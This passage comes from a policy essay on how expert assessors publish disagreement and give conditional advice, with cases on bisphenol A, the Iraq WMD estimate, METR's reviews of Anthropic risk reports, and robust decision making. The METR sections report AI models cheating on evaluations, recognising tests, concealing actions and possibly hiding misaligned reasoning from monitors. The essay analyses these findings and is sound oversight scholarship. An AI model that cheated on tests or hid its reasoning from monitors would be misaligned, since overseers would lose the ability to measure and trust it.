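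Article 30 of the EU's food law, Regulation 178/2002, requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for scientific opinions that conflict with its own. When EFSA finds a possible conflict, it must contact the other body and make sure they share all the relevant information. If a substantive dispute remains with another EU agency or a national authority, the two must either resolve it or publish a joint document that sets out the contested science and the uncertainties in the data.

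A disagreement over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastic containers and the linings of food cans, severely tested the procedure in 2023. EFSA cut the amount it considered safe to consume every day over a lifetime from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a temporary limit set in 2015, to 0.2 nanograms. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment proposed 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's new figure.

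The gap arose mainly because the two bodies based their limits on different effects. EFSA relied on a study in which bisphenol A increased the proportion of certain immune cells in mice. It estimated that the human equivalent of the relevant dose could be as low as 8.2 nanograms, then divided by 50 to allow for uncertainty, giving a limit of roughly 0.2 nanograms. The German institute did not accept that the change in immune cells showed harm, and based its limit on reduced sperm counts in animals. EMA also disputed EFSA's method, arguing that nobody had shown that the change in immune cells leads to disease.

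A compromise figure, such as 6 nanograms (the geometric mean), would have matched neither body's reading of the evidence. Because both limits were published, officials could work out where the dispute mattered. A person who takes in 100 nanograms per kilogram a day is at half the German limit and 500 times EFSA's, so the two bodies could disagree about whether that person's diet was safe. But both limits were at least 20 times stricter than the 2015 limit, so both supported tighter rules. The European Commission adopted a ban on bisphenol A in most materials that touch food in December 2024, without waiting for the two bodies to agree on a limit.

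The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets an employee challenge the agency's position by filing a differing professional opinion. A panel reviews the written objection, and one panel member comes from a list the employee supplies. A senior manager then makes the decision. The employee can appeal to the agency's leadership and ask the agency to publish the file.

Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the reactors should not run until their owner showed they could withstand shaking from newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. By then the Associated Press had obtained and reported his opinion. The procedure gave Peck a hearing and a written answer, and the agency later released the file, so outsiders could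 compare the two arguments. But the procedure did not ensure that the public heard about the dispute while the agency was still considering it.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons is a difficult example for the argument that assessors should publish their dissent. Several agencies put their disagreement in writing and turned out to be right, but the United States still went to war.

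In October 2002, the intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A few days later, on 4 October, the CIA released a shorter public version.

| Who dissented | What they doubted | Where the classified estimate put the dissent | What the public version contained |
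|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's intelligence bureau | That the evidence made a compelling case for a full nuclear weapons programme | In a box at the end of the key judgements | Nothing |
| Department of Energy, with the State Department's bureau | That Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | In the key judgements, with more detail further on | A remark that "some" specialists disagreed |
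| Air Force intelligence | That Iraq's new drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents | In the key judgement on drones | Nothing |

The State Department's bureau also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". That dissent appeared in an annex, far from the passage it disputed.

In its 2004 report on the prewar intelligence, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the public version because the agencies had removed caveats and the dissenters' names, and had left out the Air Force's objection. The names mattered in the case of the tubes because the Department of Energy, which was among the doubters, employed many of the government's specialists in uranium centrifuges. A reader who knew the department had dissented would have given the minority more weight than one who saw only the word "some".

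Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before they voted on 10 and 11 October to authorise force. According to *The Washington Post*, no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read past its five-page summary. Placing the dissents more prominently might not have changed many votes, since most of them were already in the summary and many members had other reasons for their decision. But the public had no chance to weigh the dissents. A rule on publishing disagreement therefore has to cover the summary and the public version as well as the full text.

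After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The dissenters had been right about the tubes and the drones, but no agency had dissented from the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Published dissent can only reveal errors that at least one assessor has noticed, and a lack of dissent is weak evidence that a judgement is correct if all the assessors relied on the same sources.

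### Anthropic's first sabotage report and its critics

AI developers have begun to publish their reviewers' disagreements. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a very low but not completely negligible risk that misaligned actions Claude Opus 4 took on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released two critical reviews the same day, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. Both endorsed the overall judgement but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disputes, but they chose to publish rather than wait for a consensus.

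METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ranks each disagreement by how much it matters. METR called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it made a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting that conclusion, and critical if it probably would affect it. An earlier draft listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published review lists nine minor, three significant and no critical issues, partly because Anthropic revised its report in the meantime.

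Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so people monitoring what it wrote would see signs of a deceptive motive. METR thought a model might learn not to write such reasoning down, especially if its training had discouraged it. Anthropic first told METR that training had included a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely because of the model's limited abilities. But METR had found a weakness that Anthropic had missed, and readers know about it because METR described the exchange.

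METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the first version on 11 February 2026, received METR's draft review two weeks later, and sent a revised version on 3 March. METR then completed a separate review of each version. The second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, leaves out two significant issues and six minor ones that the revision had dealt with. METR still recommends the review of the February version, because that review assesses the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Someone who read only the March review would think that Anthropic's first version was stronger than it was.

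METR also marked the issues it dropped because of private information. For example, it had wanted evidence on whether the model reasons openly when it decides to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic told METR privately that the model generally does, and METR dropped the issue. Readers can't check that answer, but they can see that METR relied on it.

Two disagreements remained important in March. METR thought that Anthropic's alignment tests might be less informative than they looked, because Opus 4.6 could recognise that they were artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In METR's own tests, the model had cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way. METR gave its position as "Uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests.

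METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put them under pressure, but could not tell how much.

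METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its support

In May 2026, METR published a more critical review. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

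Much of the problem was again a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Its argument left out the possibility that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

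A reviewer can therefore believe a conclusion for reasons that the report does not contain. As an invented example, suppose the evidence in a report leaves a reviewer 60% confident that a model cannot automate research. If the model could, there would be a 90% chance that somebody would have noticed within three months. Three months pass and nobody reports anything. The reviewer's confidence rises to:

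0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 94%

The reviewer can now agree with the developer. But when the developer made its decision on release day, the evidence supported only 60%. If the developer assesses its next model in the same way, the evidence will again support only about 60% on release day, and that model may be more dangerous.

METR's reviews of the sabotage reports separately rate the analysis, the information and METR's agreement with each claim. For the main conclusion about Opus 4.6, METR agreed with the claim and found the information sufficient, but it found significant issues with the analysis. Anthropic can see from these ratings that it should improve its method before relying on it again. A news report that an independent reviewer "agrees the risk is very low" would be accurate about METR's view but would omit its main finding, the problems with the analysis.

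### What Anthropic asks of an outside reviewer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, lists what an external review of a risk report should cover:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning and analysis are
- which of its key claims the reviewer disagrees with, and why
- what else the company could do to reduce the risks

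The reviewer also judges Anthropic's redactions, including whether any hidden passage bears on a disagreement. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but the policy otherwise lets them publish freely, including criticism of the company's conduct during the review. STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting biological tests of AI models, also has an item on disagreement.

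A review is compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, which may be private, or if a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be "highly capable". "Significantly redacted" means that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report's conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and recommended that it do so next time.

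The rule on highly capable models has a gap. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold, and that decision can determine whether anyone has to check it. An outside expert who disagrees cannot force a review. Anthropic has invited METR to review several reports, which the rule did not require, but it could stop doing so.

### When readers cannot see the grounds

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and METR differed on this threshold. One way to pass it is "dramatic acceleration", roughly meaning that AI progress has doubled in speed and that the automation of AI research is plausibly a substantial cause. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic stated in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. The company gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff to examine the question.

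On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's best estimate had capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The verdict was hard to call because the best estimate is close to Anthropic's threshold and the range extends well to either side of it. Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in her own name, said that from her reading of the findings and the policy, the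 company appeared to have passed the threshold already. Her statement is firmer than METR's, but it concerns the position in November, while METR was assessing the models of July.

Readers have little way to tell who is right. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it.

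Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He also wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

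His argument about other developers is plausible but also convenient for the company. EMA's rule requires dissenters to give their grounds as well as their dissent, and METR could give only some of its grounds. An official who sides with either METR or Anthropic therefore has to rely on that organization's reputation. A government reviewer with access to the hidden evidence could reduce this problem without making the evidence public.

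### Staged dissent, fringe views and exposed staff

A developer could use mild criticism to make its report look more credible. It might choose a friendly reviewer, accept a list of small faults, and advertise the reviewer's agreement on the main point. Gyges (2026) addresses this concern in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor.

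METR's published reviews give mixed evidence about its independence. METR found faults that embarrassed Anthropic, such as the miscounted survey answer, and in November it questioned the company's verdict on an important threshold. A reviewer that was only there for show would probably have done neither. But in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR also agreed that the risk under review was low or very low. That could be because the risk really was low or because METR is too close to the company, and the reviews alone can't show which.

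The terms of a review therefore matter as much as the reviewer's manner. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in October that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. A developer with a veto could publish the favourable reviews and withhold the rest. Anthropic had the same right over the March review of Opus 4.6, but it let METR announce that a review was under way, so a missing review would have been conspicuous. METR has said it wants to limit such rights to redacting confidential information.

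Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Its policy already bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, have a family or romantic relationship with anyone there, or live with an employee. Those rules would not exclude friends and former housemates, who are part of what worries Gyges.

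Publishing dissent could also make a fringe view look as credible as a well-supported one. If a report presents one eccentric reviewer's view alongside that of thirty others, readers may think the experts are evenly split. Others may take any disagreement to mean that nobody knows. Reporting the number of people on each side prevents the first mistake, but it doesn't show who is better informed. In the dispute over the aluminium tubes, the minority had more relevant expertise than the majority. A report should therefore also state what the dissenter knows about the disputed point and whether the dissent would change the decision. METR's severity ratings do the latter by letting readers see that nine minor issues do not amount to one critical one.

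The case for excluding a dissent is stronger when it comes without reasons, because readers cannot weigh an objection that the reviewer will not explain. NRC employees have to put their objections in writing, and EMA committee members have to give their grounds. When confidentiality prevents an explanation, as it did with METR in November, the report should state that the grounds exist and who has seen them.

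Finally, an employee whose name appears beside an objection to a profitable product may fear for their next promotion. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but an employee who thinks that a "low" risk is really moderate may have no breach to report. Under the policy, internal feedback on a risk report goes to the chief executive, the board and the Trust, but the company does not have to publish it.

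A report can protect individuals by attributing a dissent to a team, much as the Iraq estimate attributed dissents to agencies. That works less well in a small team, where colleagues can guess who objected. For surveys, the company can leave out names and print both the original and revised answers. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the five employees' original answers were informative even if the employees had good reasons to change them.

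### What kind of disagreement it is

Even a well-documented dissent is hard to use if readers can't tell what sort of dispute it is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) sorted the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break down 1,943 conclusions into their premises, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic to find where their arguments were incompatible. They called a disagreement a root if it did not depend on another.

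The table shows how often each kind of premise occurred in the arguments, and how often it was the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Extinction risk: share of premises | Extinction risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
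| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The guests spent much of their time on facts but seldom disagreed about them. In one comparison, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how gradually AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the disagreement about AI companions. One guest cited measured reductions in loneliness, and another accepted them but doubted that a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person.

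These proportions may not apply to safety assessments, because podcast guests talk about AI in general, while assessors examine a particular model and often argue about what a test showed. Language models also did most of the sorting, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 argument chains they checked. The categories are still useful because each kind of dispute needs a different response. Koçak and colleagues suggest that accumulating evidence will settle disputes about forecasts, research can narrow disputes about causes, and disputes about definitions and values need clarification or negotiation.

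The bisphenol A dispute was largely about causes. Both sides had the mouse study but disagreed about whether the change in immune cells leads to harm, so an official could fund research on that link. The dispute over the aluminium tubes was about a fact, namely what Iraq wanted them for.

The disagreement over Anthropic's research threshold involves several kinds of question. How fast its models have improved is a question of fact, and how much of the speed-up is due to AI is a question of cause. The policy also requires a forecast of whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Some of the difficulty is about definitions. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold partly to settle whether it would count a model that kept progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. The company decided it would not. If METR and Anthropic differ mainly on a definition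 like that one, another 11 weeks of access to internal data will not resolve their disagreement.

Assessors may have to ask directly about values. In the podcast arguments, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. A reviewer who writes that a risk is "not low" may think it more probable than the developer does, or may agree on the probability but consider it too high to accept. The report should make clear which the reviewer means.

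## The case for conditional advice under deep uncertainty

Assessors may be able to describe a disagreement precisely but unable to settle it before a decision is due. Supporters of conditional advice think assessors should then stop trying to settle it and state which choice is best under which assumptions, so that readers can see and challenge those assumptions. The decision-maker then has to choose the assumptions as well as the action.

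### What makes uncertainty deep

The standard definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term planning. Uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how causes lead to outcomes, how probable the possibilities are, or how good or bad each outcome would be.

The biological risk from an AI model can be deeply uncertain in three ways. Assessors disagree about whether novices fail in the laboratory because of bad advice or poor manual skills. There is no long record of AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate the probability of a future one. People also disagree about how much faster medical research would have to be to justify a slightly higher chance of an epidemic.

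A car insurer is in a much easier position because it knows the odds. It can't tell which of its customers will crash, but past claims show roughly how many will.

Uncertainty about a single number is also easier to handle than deep uncertainty. For example, METR estimates AI models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is wide, but METR had a settled way of measuring the number, so more tasks of the same kind should have narrowed it. More data helps much less when people disagree about what the data mean.

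In their RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues describe how risk management changes as uncertainty deepens. Assessors who can foresee the possible paths can list them and give each a probability. If they can foresee only the next step, they have to explore as they go, and if uncertainty is deeper still, they may have to focus on preparing for outcomes. One safety assessment can include several of these levels of uncertainty, because developers can keep a record of broken filters but not of catastrophes.

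### Stirling's argument against the single answer

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, made the best-known case for conditional advice in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 essay in *Nature*. He wants scientific advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that advisers should present several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and link each to the assumptions, values and questions behind it. He accepts ordinary risk estimates for problems such as road safety and familiar diseases, but objects that advisers treat much deeper gaps in knowledge the same way.

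One of his examples is a set of 63 studies that estimated the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, so someone who read only one would have thought the science was clear. But the results differed by many orders of magnitude across the studies, and the ranges of results for different technologies overlapped so much that an official could have cited the studies to support almost any ranking.

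Experts may also be answering different questions. Stirling distinguishes, among others, "is this safe?", "is this tolerable?" and whether something is worse than what people already have. An AI model could be no more dangerous than its competitors and still not be safe. If two assessors disagree because they answered different questions, a compromise between their verdicts won't answer either question.

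Stirling thinks institutions press for a single answer largely for political reasons. Politicians want advice that makes a decision look legitimate and protects them from blame, and a minister who can claim that the science left no alternative doesn't have to defend a value judgement. Expert committees add to the pressure because their members expect to reach a consensus. He had served on bodies that set standards for toxic substances, and thought that documenting why the experts differed would often have been more accurate and useful.

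In 1999, with funding from the consumer goods company Unilever, Stirling and his colleagues studied how leading scientific advisers viewed genetically modified (GM) crops. They asked each adviser to score and weight the policy options, which showed how the rankings depended on how each adviser framed the problem. Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use". But Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, liked having the alternatives laid out when he presented the results to her. He concluded that the obstacle to this kind of advice was the people around the minister.

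Stirling was also on the panel for the British government's 2003 scientific review of GM crops, which reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views. He found that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to win outright. But some people disliked the approach, and the panel's minutes record covert attempts to damage his career. By 2010, the government had not used the approach again.

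This is mostly one participant's account, and a minister's warm reaction to a presentation doesn't show that the presentation improved her decisions. Stirling's example of the Bank of England is stronger because the practice is routine. Members of its rate-setting committee recommend different rates, and the Bank publishes their reasons. The committee still sets one rate, so publishing the differences doesn't prevent a decision. But the committee can change the rate at its next meeting, whereas a developer may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model.

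### How robust decision making works

Stirling's approach tells advisers what to disclose but gives them less help in comparing the options. Lempert and colleagues developed a method for that, called robust decision making. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The method has five main steps:

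1. **List the options.** The analysts and the parties to the decision agree on the possible actions, the goals, the factors they can't control, and how all of these might interact. For an AI model, the actions could include full release, limited release and no release.
2. **Run the options through many futures.** A computer combines different values of the uncertain factors to create hundreds, thousands or even millions of cases, and calculates how each option performs. A future counts as plausible if no available information rules it out.
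3. **Find where each option fails.** The analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common. Limited release might fail mainly in futures where an approved partner leaks its access.
4. **Improve the options.** Often this means adding a rule for changing course, with a sign to watch for and a response to it. The analysts then test the new option in the same way.
5. **State the trade-offs.** The parties see which option does best under which conditions, and what they would give up by choosing another.

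RAND researchers used an early version to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology. They generated 1,611 futures from an economic model with 30 uncertain inputs. All of these futures matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but led to very different emissions by the middle of the next century. A tax alone worked best if climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise, a tax combined with subsidies was better. The researchers then ran a computer search for futures that contradicted this advice and found none.

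In their 2003 study of sustainable development, Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed near-term strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that adjust over time. One had a "safety valve", which *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes as a way to make sure emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive.

Analysts can still use probabilities with this method. Lempert and colleagues find them more useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain, and recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

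Ziosi and colleagues write that the suitability of robust decision making and similar techniques for frontier AI "remains largely untested". They also consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions under high uncertainty. The RAND researchers could check their economic model against 50 years of data, but nobody has a comparable record of how attackers use advanced AI. A computer could generate a million futures from a poor model of attackers and miss the one that matters. For now, AI assessors may do better with a few futures that outsiders can examine.

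### A release decision without a forecast

Suppose a system will turn out to be either harmless or harmful, and a developer must choose among full release, limited release to approved users, and no release. The table gives invented payoffs, in an arbitrary unit that combines benefits and harms.

| Option | If harmless | If harmful | Highest expected value when the chance of harm is | Largest regret |
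|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −1,000 | Below about 4% | 1,000 |
| Limited release | +60 | −80 | About 4% to 43% | 80 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | Above about 43% | 100 |

If *p* is the chance that the system is harmful, the expected values are:

Full release: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

Limited release: 60(1 − *p*) − 80*p* = 60 − 140*p*

No release: 0

Full release is better than limited release when 40 > 960*p*, that is, when *p* is below about 4.2%. Limited release is better than no release when 60 > 140*p*, that is, when *p* is below about 42.9%. This extends the earlier cut-off rule for a single safeguard to a choice among three options.

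An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in that future. If the system is harmless, limited release yields 60 and full release would have yielded 100, so limited release has a regret of 40. If the system is harmful, limited release loses 80 and no release would have lost nothing, so limited release has a regret of 80. The largest regret for full release is 1,000. For no release it is 100, the benefit forgone if the system is harmless. A developer that wants to minimize its largest regret should therefore choose limited release, for which that figure is 80.

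This rule doesn't need a probability, but it involves a value judgement, because a missed benefit counts as a loss. Someone who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would choose no release, since losing nothing is better than losing 80. The assessor should therefore state which rule the advice follows.

A report could present the result like this:

> Limited release has the highest expected value if the chance that the system is harmful is between about 4% and 43%. Full release is better below that range, and we advise against any release above it. Limited release also has the smallest worst-case regret. We do not give a single probability because our reviewers disagree about how attackers would use the system. This advice assumes that limiting access would prevent about 92% of the loss from a harmful system. If it would prevent only half, limited release would have the highest expected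 value only between about 7% and 11%, and not releasing the system would have the smallest worst-case regret.

Reviewers who put the chance of harm at 10% and 30% could both sign the first paragraph and recommend limited release. An executive who wanted full release would have to argue that the chance was below 4% or that the payoffs were wrong. The second paragraph shows where more evidence would help most. If the access controls prevented only half the loss, the two reviewers would no longer recommend the same thing, so the developer would probably learn more from testing the controls than from debating the chance of harm.

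The fourth step, improving the options, would also help. Suppose the developer limits access for half the period, then reviews the evidence and learns whether the system is harmful. The developer then moves to full release if the system is harmless and withdraws it otherwise. With benefits and harms spread evenly over time, this staged release yields 80 if the system is harmless (30 from limited access and 50 from full release) and loses 40 if it is harmful. Its largest regret is only 40, and it has the highest expected value whenever the chance of harm is between about 2% and 67%.

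The improvement depends on how reliably the review detects harm. If the review missed the harm, the developer would move to full release and lose another 500. In the harmful future, a more than 8% chance of missing the harm would make staged release lose more on average than keeping access limited throughout. A developer that recommends staged release should therefore explain how likely its review is to detect a problem.

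### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon on software tasks. The result was conditional, because METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

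| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, so its results estimate how well a model does the work as intended. This can understate the model's skill, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it.

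By excluding the cheating attempts, METR avoided guessing what the model would otherwise have done, but it also had no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the desired score by any means. That may be relevant to concerns about a model getting around restrictions. But it is a poor guide to whether the model can do long research projects, because a real project has no hidden answer to find. The estimate is also well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

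METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Had it published only one, readers could have concluded that the model was unremarkable or that it was an enormous advance, depending on the figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Either figure alone would also have hidden how much the result depended on cheating, which is important evidence about the model's propensities.

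METR still judged that the model was not significantly more capable than other leading models, could not fully automate AI research, and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. An assessment can therefore report a conditional measurement alongside a firm judgement, provided readers can see that the judgement depends on different evidence. The evaluation was not fully independent, however, because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, but said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review.

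METR also gave a conditional reading of the model's misbehaviour. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, because the company might then catch more serious problems too. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record would therefore be good news only if the monitoring still worked. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't establish whether it does, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

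### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem on a larger scale, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

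Better tests before release would help, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. They add that models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

The international report has some features of conditional advice. It includes four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which range from stagnation to faster improvement. But it makes no policy recommendations, so each government has to determine for itself which policy would work best in each scenario. Leaving out recommendations may have helped experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations to work on one document.

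*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments cannot rely on a single forecast of AI progress through 2030. It proposes conditional controls that officials revise as evidence arrives.

Reversible measures make the dilemma less severe. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and other developers added safeguards as a precaution, which they can relax if later evidence is reassuring. A government could limit access to a model for a year and set a date for reviewing the limit. If the model were harmless, the main loss would be a year of reduced benefits.

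Releasing a model's weights publicly is much harder to reverse. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. The staged release in the example above would therefore stop working once the weights were public, so an assessor should treat releasing them as a separate decision. Temporary rules can also outlast their purpose because officials and companies get used to them. A review date reduces that risk only if the rule expires when no one renews it.

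### Who chooses the assumptions

One objection to conditional advice is that it leaves the choice to whoever already has power. A firm verdict against release would at least be an obstacle for a chief executive with a product to sell. If the assessor instead writes that full release is best when the chance of harm is below 4%, the executive can assume the chance is that low.

Stirling replies that a single definitive answer is even easier to manipulate, because political pressure can shape it before anyone outside sees it. Conditional advice makes the pressure more visible, though he calls it "not a panacea" and doesn't claim that it removes the effects of power. His reply is convincing when the advice is public and the decision-maker has to answer for the choice. It is much weaker inside a company that can keep the assessment private. The decision-maker should therefore have to state in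 writing which assumptions they relied on. An executive who had written "we assume that the chance of serious harm is below 4%" would have to defend that figure to the board, to reviewers and perhaps later in court.

### Who chooses the futures

Authors can also slant a report by choosing which futures to include. Suppose a developer lists ten futures for the system in the earlier example, nine of them minor variations on the harmless case. Full release is then the best option in nine futures out of ten, and a hurried reader may conclude that it is 90% likely to be the right choice. Even if all ten futures were equally probable, full release would lose 10 on average while limited release would gain 46. The developer could also raise the count to 99 out of 100 by dividing the harmless case more finely, without learning anything about the system.

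Lempert and colleagues try to prevent this by making the set of futures as varied as possible and having a computer search for cases where the favoured strategy fails. This protects against an analyst's wishful thinking, but the computer can search only the futures the model can represent. They also want the people affected by a decision to help choose the futures and the measures of success. In their demonstration, RAND experts stood in for those people, which is a weaker check than involving real opponents.

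For AI, a practical safeguard would be to let an outside reviewer add futures and change the payoffs, and to publish the results. The reviewer could ask, for example, what happens if a thief copies the model in its first month. If limited release still came out ahead, the developer's recommendation would be more credible. If it didn't, readers would know which assumption the recommendation depended on. The reviewer might choose slanted futures too, but readers could compare the reviewer's list with the developer's.

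### What happens if nobody acts

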